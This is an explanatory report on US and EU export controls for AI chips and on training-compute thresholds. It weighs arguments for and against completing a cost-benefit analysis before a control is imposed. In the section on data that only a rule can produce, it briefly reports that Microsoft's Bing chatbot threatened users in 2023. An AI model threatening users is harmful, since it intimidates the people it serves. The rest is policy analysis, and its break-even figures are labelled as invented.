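# Cost and Feasibility Analysis Before Export Controls and Compute Thresholds

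## How export controls and compute thresholds work, and what a prior analysis covers

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries. Governments apply export controls to weapons and to dual-use goods, which are products, software or technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as a computer that can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. In the United States, the State Department handles arms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the dual-use controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since 2022, BIS has used that authority to restrict exports of chips that train and run AI models. Lawmakers in the EU and some US states have also begun to regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them.

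Export controls and compute thresholds both depend on a number that someone has to choose and enforce. A prior analysis assesses a rule's costs, feasibility, required data and alternatives before the rule takes effect. The dispute over whether regulators should have to complete one first is older than the debate about AI. Congress and the computer industry were already arguing about it in the 1990s over rules for supercomputers.

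### How a dual-use control works

An export control starts with the Commerce Control List, which BIS keeps and in which each entry has a classification number (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Most electronics are harmless, so the entry also needs a cut-off on some measurable technical property to separate the chips of concern from those in a games console.

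In the 1990s, export controls set thresholds for computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Thresholds for AI chips use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

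Cut-offs of this sort become outdated as computers get faster. New desktop computers in 2004 already ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, and the executive branch had by then raised the control level several times. They add that a machine's actual speed depends on its workload, and that users had learned to link independent computers into clusters. A buyer who could not get one fast machine could sometimes use many slower ones instead. BIS now accounts for clustering by adding up the TPP of all the chips in a group, a sum it calls aggregate TPP.

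Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the one that matters most for AI chips is D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Officials review each licence application under a stated policy, which may be lenient or close to a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Cremean notes that unlisted items of US origin are still subject to rules on end users and end uses.

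Checks after shipment are meant to catch diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or country that the licence rules exclude. The traditional tool is post-shipment verification, an official visit to confirm that the item is where the exporter said it would be. Congress made these visits compulsory for fast computers in 1997, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, though McLoughlin and Fergusson report that many critics thought them ineffective. Inspectors can confirm where a machine is, but they learn much less about what it computes or for whom.

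Renting makes that weakness worse, because a company barred from buying a chip can use one over the internet in a third country's data center. BIS restricted the practice in November 2026 through what this report calls the remote access rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. That is the peak computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already in place can come under the rule when the data center takes on a different customer. If a data center will not or cannot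 supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The exporter now has to know who its customer's customers are and who owns them, which is far more information than it would need under a rule about shipping physical goods.

### What a training-compute threshold counts

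A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which legal duties apply to the model or its developer. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using large amounts of text or other data, and the total includes every operation in that process.

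The difference from a chip control is the difference between a speed limit and an odometer. TPP rates how fast hardware can work, while a training threshold adds up the work done. The two are connected by time:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved*

A group of 750 H100s, about the limit in the remote access rule, would need more than four years of continuous running at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations, a figure that BIS has used as a cut-off for AI models. A hundred thousand of the same chips would need twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so both would take longer, but the ratio between the times holds. A limit on speed therefore slows a developer without capping total operations, while a limit on total operations does not restrict how fast a developer can reach it.

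A developer can also estimate the count without looking at the hardware. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 9 × 10^25 operations. Both methods rely on the developer's own records. Officials can trace chips through factories, ports and customs declarations, but a training run leaves no comparable trail.

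The consequences of exceeding a limit usually differ too. An exporter may not ship a controlled product without a licence, while a developer that exceeds a training threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, may proceed but must do things like notify the regulator, test the model and report serious incidents.

The AI Diffusion Rule combined the two designs by using a count of training operations as the technical parameter in an export control. BIS issued the rule in January 2025 to set worldwide licensing for AI chips and to require a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it, including its control on weights, in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls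 In The Cloud* (2026).

### The four questions of a prior analysis

**What will enforcement and compliance cost?** The government pays for licensing officers, investigators and visits abroad. Companies pay for lawyers, record-keeping and customer checks, and lose sales. The rules also burden organizations outside the trade, such as a hospital abroad that waits months for a server.

Benefits are harder to estimate, because a weapon that a rival state did not build has no market price. Analysts sometimes use a break-even analysis, which works out how large an unmeasured benefit must be to justify a known cost. Suppose a control costs $2 billion a year, and officials put the harm it guards against at $100 billion. The control breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that harm by two percentage points. The calculation cannot show that the control achieves such a cut, but it gives officials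 a specific claim to defend.

**Do the needed data exist?** The remote access rule works only if a data center in, say, Malaysia can find out who ultimately owns each of its customers. A training threshold works only if developers count operations the same way and somebody else can check the count. Even if the data exist, the regulator may not be able to get them, because they are in a company's private logs or in a country that does not cooperate.

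A prior analysis covers whether controls on the target can work at all, which depends on foreign availability and controllability. Foreign availability is the supply of comparable goods from non-US sources in amounts that would make a US control ineffective. The US computer industry warned for years that restrictions would only send buyers to non-US competitors. Controllability is how far government and sellers can track and restrict a good at a cost they are willing to bear. It depends on the good's size, price, numbers sold and the length of its resale chain. A few dozen room-sized machines that need the maker's engineers to keep them running are much easier to track than a million chips sold through distributors. A good can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a product that only American firms make may still be too small and too common to trace.

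Instead of requiring a licence, regulators can ask for reports, audits or advance notice. For example, under the remote access rule, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it waives the requirement for recipients with US headquarters or a US parent if the supplier files detailed monthly reports.

The answers depend on one another, so it helps to work on them together. A higher cut-off reduces the number of licences and the cost, but it lets more through. A reporting duty costs less than a licence and may also be the only way to collect the data that a licensing rule would need.

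### What US law demands

No single US statute requires a full prior analysis of dual-use controls. Four legal texts contain parts of the duty, and the most strongly worded one has the weakest means of enforcement.

In the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4811), Congress declared it US policy to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. It also called for continuing evaluation of how the controls affect American technological leadership. Congress stated that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective and that the government should limit its use of unilateral controls. It also recognized that enforcement needs robust monitoring, intelligence and investigation. Under the section's closing paragraph, the government may use its powers under the Act only to further all of these aims.

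Together, these paragraphs nearly cover the questions about cost and controllability. But Congress did not prescribe a method or require a written or published analysis, so an official who considered the economy carefully but wrote nothing down can claim to have complied.

The Act is more specific about "emerging and foundational technologies". When agencies identify these technologies under § 4817 of the U.S. Code, they must consider the technologies' development in foreign countries, how controls may affect their development in the United States, and how effectively controls would limit their spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. In a law review note, Cremean applies these criteria to AI and finds that controls on AI hardware bring marginal short-term benefits at best. But agencies have to use the criteria only when identifying technologies under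 § 4817. The President's general power to control exports, in § 4812, has no such list, so whether the criteria apply depends on which power BIS relies on.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary rules. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export control functions from both the comment procedure and the judicial review. The President need only notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations and explain the intent and rationale of the proposed amendments. In 1991, ACUS, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, described the same arrangement under the previous export statute.

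The exemption explains why BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at or soon after publication, with public comments taken afterwards. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments run until 19 January 2027. There can be a good reason to take comments afterwards. In *Export Controls* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that BIS made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before the comment period ended to prevent buyers from stockpiling in the meantime.

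Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review*, is the closest thing to a general duty of prior analysis. President Clinton issued it in 1993, and President Trump amended it in February 2025. The order covers dual-use export controls. Section 3(d)(2) exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions, but not those "involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services". The order directs agencies to identify and assess alternatives to direct regulation, to consider the costs of enforcement and compliance for government, companies and the public, to use the best information they can reasonably obtain, and to adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. For rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, agencies must also give the White House budget office a more detailed assessment of costs, benefits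 and alternatives.

That covers nearly all of the four questions. But the order is an instruction from the President to the agencies and gives outsiders no right to sue. The budget office's regulatory administrator can also exempt whole categories of rules. The White House ultimately decides how much analysis a control receives, and it may also want the control quickly.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is narrower, but BIS must comply with it because the exemption in § 4821 lists only sections of title 5 of the U.S. Code, and this Act is in title 44. Before a federal agency collects information from ten or more people, it must estimate the hours and money its paperwork requirements will cost the public and get the budget office's approval. This burden estimate covers filling in licence applications, keeping records and filing reports. It leaves out lost sales, slower research and the cost of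 inspectors abroad, so it can be small for a control that costs an industry billions.

### What EU practice demands

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, made a broader commitment in a 2016 law-making agreement with the European Parliament and the Council (the body of member state governments). It agreed to assess the impact of initiatives likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, including the secondary rules it adopts under existing laws. An impact assessment defines the problem, compares the costs and benefits of several options, and explains how the Commission will monitor the result. An internal panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews the draft and can send it back. In urgent cases the Commission may go ahead without an assessment, but under its guidelines staff should then publish the supporting evidence within three months.

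Parliament and the Council promised to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. A number added to a law during negotiations, as the AI Act's training-compute threshold was, can therefore become binding without its own impact assessment.

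## The case for completing the analysis before imposing a control

US law requires parts of this analysis before a control is imposed, but nobody outside the government can enforce those requirements. Some critics think this gap produces bad rules. Stephen Heifetz, a former US national security official who is now a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, makes the general argument in *National Security Regulation and the Decline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He notes that when the government tightens emission standards, it has to weigh the higher price of cars against benefits such as fewer doctor's visits for pollution-related illness. But once officials invoke national security, he writes, they generally conclude that the benefits override any cost, often without checking whether they do.

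Heifetz's main example is a set of rules proposed in 2024 to restrict American investment in semiconductor, quantum computing and AI companies with certain links to China. Some of these companies operate in the United States, and their Chinese links are not always obvious, so investors and lenders would need lawyers to check thousands of deals a year. The government stated that "the national security benefits, while qualitative, will outweigh the compliance costs". Heifetz objects that it never estimated how much the rules would reduce the flow of money to the Chinese sectors, which was their aim. He expects European and Japanese money to replace the American money.

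Heifetz admits that the data are sparse. He cites one study estimating that government screening of foreign investment cuts dealmaking by more than 10 percent, and another estimating that export controls cost affected US suppliers $130 billion in market value. Neither estimate measures how much security the rules provided, so they don't establish that the rules fail. He therefore asks only that the government collect the data, use them in its decisions and stop being "wittingly blind to the relative costs and benefits of these rules".

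### Whether the statute already requires it

Cremean goes further and argues that Congress has already decided the question. She reads the Export Control Reform Act to mean that regulators should control AI only after an economic impact assessment. She also treats the criteria in § 4817 (foreign development, effects on US development and effectiveness abroad) as a balancing test for whether regulators can and should control a given AI technology.

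Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, supports only part of this argument, because it requires agencies to use its criteria only when they identify technologies. The Commerce Secretary then decides how strictly to control each one. At that stage, the Secretary must consider which countries are already under restrictions and who might use the technology for what, but need not consider costs. The Secretary may also impose interim controls immediately.

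Cremean has a stronger basis in § 4811 of the U.S. Code. It calls for an evaluation of American technological leadership, which officials must apply "in imposing controls" under § 4812, the President's general power. That requirement covers the AI chip rules whether or not BIS relies on § 4817. But the phrase "full consideration of the impact on the economy" was already in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and it did not prevent the disputes over supercomputers in the 1990s.

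Judges are unlikely to enforce these duties. Cremean found one challenge to how the government has applied the 2018 Act. FedEx brought it after being fined for carrying packages that contained restricted goods, and argued that the rules forced it to police its packages on an almost unlimited scale. The trial court asked only whether the rules were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, found that they were, and dismissed the case. FedEx lost its appeal in 2022.

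Congress did create one duty to review existing controls. Under § 4824 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary must report every year on how well the controls address threats, how they affect US scientific and technological leadership, and whether other countries' controls are consistent with them. If done thoroughly, these reports would supply much of the data Heifetz wants, and officials could use them when designing the next control.

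### How an unenforceable control does harm

The practical argument for analysing first is that a control officials cannot enforce still burdens everyone who obeys it, while smugglers avoid the cost by ignoring the rules. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the US limits on sales to China, but in 2025 the government restricted that chip too. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the change, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), an article from a Washington think tank on technology policy.

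Meanwhile, the targeted buyer may find another supplier. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Cremean writes, Dutch and Japanese companies delivered the same products in record quantities until their governments adopted similar controls. The Chinese chipmakers Huawei and SMIC now make chips with machines they bought during that time. An assessment of foreign availability would have identified those suppliers, although a long public assessment would also have given Chinese buyers more time to stock up.

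A control that fails this way can also weaken later ones, because a country can only withhold what others still buy from it. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chipmakers, reported that recent controls were causing many customers around the world to shift to non-US suppliers. It asked the government to find out how often foreign manufacturers were replacing American chips in their designs. Heifetz sees the same problem in financial sanctions, which work because so much trade runs through dollars and American banks. He cites a French central bank study that found US sanctions on Russia had reduced the world's reliance on the dollar.

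Finally, the control can harm the industry it is supposed to protect. The chipmakers earn roughly 70 percent of their revenue overseas and spend roughly 20 percent of revenue on research and development. If that ratio held, every $1 billion of lost sales would cut research and development spending by about $200 million. Cremean reports that China buys 31.4 percent of the world's semiconductors and that American firms supply 53.4 percent of those purchases, which makes US sales to China about a sixth of the world market. The AI chip controls cover only the advanced part of that trade, so only some of those sales were at risk.

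The strength of this argument depends on how many shipments a control misses. Most controls stop some shipments and miss others, and a partial stop can be worth having. Cremean herself notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose 2025 model appeared to match American ones, named a shortage of computing power caused by US export controls as its main obstacle.

The claim that controls speed up Chinese substitutes is harder to test. ITIF points to a Chinese government semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan, set up in 2024. But it also lists funds of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 139 billion in 2014, before the AI chip controls began in 2022. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much urgency the controls added. Cremean's example has the same weakness. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, Chinese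 engineers used a domestic design in the Sunway TaihuLight, which was the world's fastest computer for two years. But China had already built a Sunway supercomputer with its own processors in 2011.

Mistakes in export controls also tend to last, which strengthens the case for catching them early. Heifetz explains that the government often applies these controls in secret, without court review. Each company knows only its own losses, so companies struggle to form a coalition, and those that complain risk looking unpatriotic. A seriously flawed export control may therefore not face the lawsuits and organized opposition that a similarly flawed environmental rule would.

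### Consulting before the rule takes effect

Industry groups want the government to hear from them earlier. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the Commerce Department to evaluate whether past chip controls had achieved their objectives and whether other policy tools might work better. It also asked the department to revive an advisory committee on export administration that the Biden administration had promised to re-establish. Liz O'Bagy, who leads AI policy at TechNet, a technology trade group, urged Congress to give BIS more money and technical staff before adding new mandates. O'Bagy argued that cloud companies would struggle to identify remote users and their locations reliably. BIS has since given data centers and their suppliers a similar task.

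These groups represent companies that lose sales under the controls, so they have good reason to count costs more carefully than benefits. Their forecasts of lost American leadership deserve suspicion, but their technical objections are easier to check. In January 2025, BIS required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled unless an approved company attested otherwise, in some cases by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that BIS had not specified whether to count "dummy" transistors, which only help the layers of a chip form evenly. It added that a factory sometimes needed an attestation about the finished chip from the packaging company before it could send that company the unfinished one. Anyone who knows how chips are made could have raised both points before the rule took effect.

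Companies had even less warning of the remote access rule. BIS released the text on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it included changes that observers had not generally anticipated, with major implications for many industries.

ACUS, which had no commercial interest in export controls, also supported consultation. In 1991, it recommended that Congress repeal the exemption of export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress had created the exemption in 1949, partly because it saw export controls as a temporary extension of wartime measures, and ACUS noted that more than forty years later the controls showed no sign of ending. The ordinary procedure already had an exception for military and foreign affairs, so officials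 could still skip the comment period when they needed to. ACUS also wanted the Commerce Department to take public comments, where feasible, before deciding whether buyers could get a product from foreign sources. The statute at the time called for proposed rules with "meaningful opportunity for public comment" where practicable, but section 4821 of the current law has no such provision.

Before imposing new controls, BIS invited comments in 2018 on fourteen categories of emerging technology, including AI. Cremean reports that commenters objected to blanket categories and asked for controls on specific technologies. BIS then issued few direct controls on AI software, one of which covered neural networks that automate the analysis of satellite and other geographic imagery. Cremean thinks that control was justified, because the software could help an adversary find American forces and its military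 uses far outweigh its civilian ones. Someone who wanted broad controls in 2018 could instead see the episode as a harmful delay.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who ask for analysis first may be making a strong or a weak demand. The strong demand is that a government show that a control's benefits exceed its costs before imposing it. The weak one requires only a written estimate of the effects and a list of the alternatives.

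Under the strong claim, gaps in officials' knowledge block the control, whereas under the weak claim officials write down those gaps and may go ahead. Heifetz makes the weak claim. O'Bagy comes closer to the strong one in asking for measures "capable of delivering measurable national security benefits". Cremean is in between. She wants regulators to assess every AI control for effectiveness before they adopt it, and to stop controlling goods that are already widely available.

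The weak claim is easier to defend, but it could become a formality, since a statement that qualitative benefits would outweigh compliance costs would almost satisfy it. To be useful, the estimate has to include a number that later evidence could contradict, such as the fall in investment that Heifetz looked for. Officials also have to pick the right number. Measuring only dollars would miss part of the purpose of the investment rules, because their designers worried about the managerial help and business contacts that come with American money, which a European investor may not replace.

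### When nobody can price the benefit

The main objection to both claims is that security benefits have no price, and officials may disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much harm a rival's weapon would do. On this view, comparing a guessed benefit with a precise compliance cost makes the guess look scientific and gives too much weight to the costs that people can count.

Break-even analysis partly answers this. All the figures in the following example are invented.

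A government is considering a licence requirement for a type of chip. It expects the rule to cost $1 billion a year, made up of $50 million for officials, $250 million for compliance and $700 million in lost profits. It fears that a rival state will use the chips to build a weapon. Analysts estimate that keeping all the chips from the rival would lower the yearly chance of this happening by five percentage points, and they assume that stopping half would lower it by half as much.

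*share of shipments the control must stop = yearly cost ÷ (0.05 × value of the harm)*

| Value officials put on the harm | Yearly benefit if the control stops every shipment | Share it must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | Cannot break even |
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | 40% |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

If officials put the harm anywhere above $50 billion, they can stop arguing about its exact value and ask whether inspectors could intercept 40 percent of the shipments. People who know the trade can answer that question better than they can estimate the dollar value of the harm a weapon would do.

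The same method can compare alternatives. Suppose a reporting duty would cost $200 million a year and stop 15 percent of the shipments. With the harm at $50 billion, its benefit would be $375 million and its net gain $175 million. To be the better choice, the licence requirement would have to stop more than 47 percent of shipments, because its benefit must now exceed its cost by more than $175 million.

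Break-even analysis does not satisfy the strong claim, since someone still has to judge whether the control will reach the required share. It can also mislead, because the example assumes that each chip stopped reduces the danger equally. If the rival wants 20,000 chips but needs only 1,000 for the weapon, a control that stops 90 percent of them does not prevent the weapon, because 2,000 still arrive.

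Officials could also assume a harm large enough to justify almost any control. If they put it at $1 trillion, the licence requirement breaks even by stopping 2 percent of shipments. But it would still have to stop nearly 17 percent to beat the reporting duty, which stops 15 percent at a fifth of the cost. With a harm that large, the choice depends almost entirely on which procedure stops more chips, and officials can investigate that without putting a price on security.

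## The case for acting before the analysis is complete

Buyers targeted by a control can prepare for it while officials study it. Defenders of acting first argue that a government can therefore lose the chance to impose a useful control. They add that officials cannot publish much of the evidence, and that companies withhold some of the data until a rule requires them to report it. They also say that waiting may be worse than a badly designed rule when the possible harm is huge and permanent.

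### Buyers who stock up

A buyer who learns of a coming control can order years of supply before it starts. That is partly why BIS did not take comments before its October 2022 chip rules took effect, and GAO reports that BIS gave the same reason for two follow-up rules a year later. BIS brought the 2022 controls into force in three steps between 7 and 21 October and took comments until 12 December. Section 4817 would have required it to take comments first. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said it did not use that section because of "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions".

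The best evidence that notice matters comes from 2023. BIS released the follow-up rules on 17 October and gave companies 30 days before the chip restrictions applied. Nvidia had already filled its 2023 orders from China, according to Fortune (2023), and tried to use the 30 days to deliver some of the more than $5 billion of chips that Chinese companies had ordered for 2024. A week after the release, the government told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately.

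Buyers of chipmaking machines had more warning. The Dutch government announced restrictions in June 2023 that took full effect in January 2024. China's imports of Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, reached $1.1 billion in December 2023, almost 1,000 percent more than a year earlier, according to The Edge Singapore. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, described a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

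Customs figures overstate the effect, though. China imported nearly $40 billion of chipmaking machines in 2023, Quartz reports, but it had imported more than $41 billion in 2021, before the US rules, so part of the 2023 surge was a recovery from a weaker year. TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) also puts the wait for delivery at six months to a year, so Chinese companies placed most of the orders for that summer's deliveries before the Dutch announcement. When delivery takes this long, a month's notice mainly lets buyers collect what they have already ordered.

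The largest known stocks of chips built up for a different reason, which is that Nvidia could legally sell slower chips to China for a year. The 2022 rules covered its best chips partly because they exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia made slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. Bloomberg's *Tencent stockpiled Nvidia AI chips for a couple of generations* reports that in November 2023 Tencent's president said the company had enough H800s for at least "a couple" more generations of its AI model. Baidu's chief executive said that month that Baidu had enough chips for two years of work on its own model. A year of legal sales probably added more to these companies' stocks than 30 days' notice could have. Officials might have shortened that year by asking chip designers, before the rule came out, how easily they could get below the limit.

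Secrecy has limits too, because buyers can guess. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. They asked for about a million, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. The government restricted the H20 in April, after Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth of the order, which totaled more than $12 billion. The surprise kept much of the order out of China, and a public comment period would have let more through.

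That is a good argument for acting quietly and quickly, but it doesn't explain why officials would skip an internal estimate. GAO reports that BIS began drafting the first rule in spring 2022. Before releasing it, BIS had the White House budget office and six other agencies review the text, and consulted an advisory committee with industry members about limiting market disruption. Officials who could do all that without a public announcement could also have written down how many chips they expected to stop.

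### Evidence that officials cannot publish

Governments often learn about weapons programmes from spies and intercepted messages, and publishing that evidence could expose the source. A public analysis would then have to leave out the main reason for the control, so readers would see its full costs but only a rough account of its benefits.

Officials can deal with this by writing a classified assessment and publishing a summary. BIS did something similar for the threat in its October 2022 rule, where it quoted the intelligence agencies' public forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS also described how advanced chips help to model nuclear explosions and missile flight. But evidence of a serious threat doesn't show that a control will reduce it, so the summary should also include the expected effect on shipments.

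Most evidence about costs is unclassified. Companies hold it, and they worry more about competitors seeing it than about spies. BIS already lets a company that comments on a rule submit one version with its confidential figures and another for the public.

Defenders of secrecy are right that a published estimate might help smugglers. If officials revealed that they expected to miss most shipments through one port, smugglers would use it. A public summary can avoid this by giving a national range and leaving out the ports. The harder problem is that officials may be careless with a classified estimate because few people can check it. Even so, the estimate would give cleared congressional staff and auditors a dated record to compare with later results.

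### Data that only a rule can produce

Some of the data an analysis needs may not exist until a government requires someone to collect them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument for AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models or document risks. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

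Casper and colleagues doubt that companies will volunteer evidence of danger. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also note that industries facing regulation, including tobacco, have repeatedly called for more research as a way to delay action. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy, describes a related danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. If an agency cannot act until its analysis is complete, those companies have a reason to delay the analysis.

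The argument for acting before the analysis is complete is strong for a training-compute threshold that only triggers registration. Casper and colleagues say that the worst result would be some unintended paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI. That is itself a cost estimate, and an agency could easily check it by asking a few developers how long the forms would take.

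The argument is much weaker for export licences. A licence requirement is a substantive rule because it limits what a seller may do, and Casper and colleagues themselves want careful cost-benefit analysis for such rules. Much of the relevant data already exists in sales records and customs declarations. But officials may have to impose a reporting duty before they can learn who rents chips in foreign data centers.

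### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

A government may also have to act on dangers whose probability it cannot estimate. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" where damage may be serious or irreversible. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) thought this weak version sensible but considered stronger versions useless as guides, because regulating creates risks too. Even the weak version requires some idea of cost, since officials cannot otherwise tell which measures are cost-effective.

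A more demanding argument starts from Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One rule for such cases, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates the rule with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, B looks like the sensible choice.

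Gardiner took three of his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls's theory of justice. The odds must be unknown, the chooser must care little about the gains given up, and the worst outcomes must be unacceptable. Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic.

Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein disagrees, because the objection assumes known odds. Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people act as if they assign a probability to everything. Sunstein answers that a choice can reveal someone's guess without giving the guess any basis. He takes two other objections more seriously. The first is that Rawls's conditions make the conclusion almost trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe, while real precautions often cost a great deal. The second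 is that officials are rarely completely ignorant of the odds. They can often say that a risk lies between, say, 1 and 5 percent, and break-even analysis may then be enough to decide whether to act.

Sunstein is still closer to the defenders of early action than his criticisms suggest. He finds strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. If governments take too many precautions as a result, he says, "well, so be it". But he wants officials to compare roughly how bad the worst outcomes are and how much they would give up by choosing each option, which they can often do without knowing the probabilities.

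Export controls fit maximin badly because they rarely remove the worst outcome. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that they can slow China's technological progress but should not be expected to stop it. The worst case without a control is that a rival builds the weapon, and the worst case with one may be that the rival builds it anyway and American companies also lose sales. Strictly applied, maximin would then favor no control. To avoid that conclusion, officials have to show that the control would prevent the weapon or delay it long enough to matter, which again requires analyzing foreign availability and controllability.

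### What a delay costs

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance lets agencies consider deferral when data are missing, but notes that both the delay and the research have costs. Sunstein points out that the missing data usually also prevent officials from calculating the cost of the delay.

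Officials can still work out what the choice depends on. In the invented chip control example, with the harm put at $50 billion, the control costs $1 billion a year and would bring $2.5 billion a year if it stopped every shipment. Suppose officials see a three in four chance that it will stop 60 percent of shipments, for a net gain of $0.5 billion a year, and a one in four chance that it will stop only 20 percent, for a net loss of $0.5 billion a year. They could learn which is true from a six-month study. If they skip the study, they will keep the control for five years whether or not it works well enough to cover its cost.

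| What officials do | Expected net gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Impose the control at once, without a study | $1.25 billion |
| Study it in secret for six months and impose it only if it works | $1.69 billion |
| Do the same study in public, while the rival buys two years' supply | $0.49 billion |

In the public case, the control stops nothing for its first two years because the rival is using chips it has already stockpiled. Sellers have already earned their profits on those chips, so during that time the control costs only the $300 million a year for officials and compliance.

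With these numbers, the secret study is worth the wait unless officials think the chance of a leak is above about 36 percent. Leaks are a real possibility. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that a US ban put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk, and BIS has described a speech by the National Security Advisor that September as a preview of the October rule. Imposing the control at once, studying it for six months and withdrawing it if it fails would do slightly better than the secret study, at $1.81 billion, provided officials do withdraw it.

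### Too few people for both jobs

Defenders of acting first have a practical answer to these replies, which is that the small group drafting the rule would often also have to write the internal estimate, the classified assessment and the public summary. When BIS released the October 2022 rule, the law firm ArentFox Schiff remarked in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) that it now understood why the agency's regulation writers had been so hard to reach for two weeks. That is only an anecdote, but GAO also found a backlog, with BIS still reviewing some of the comments on its October 2023 rules in October 2024.

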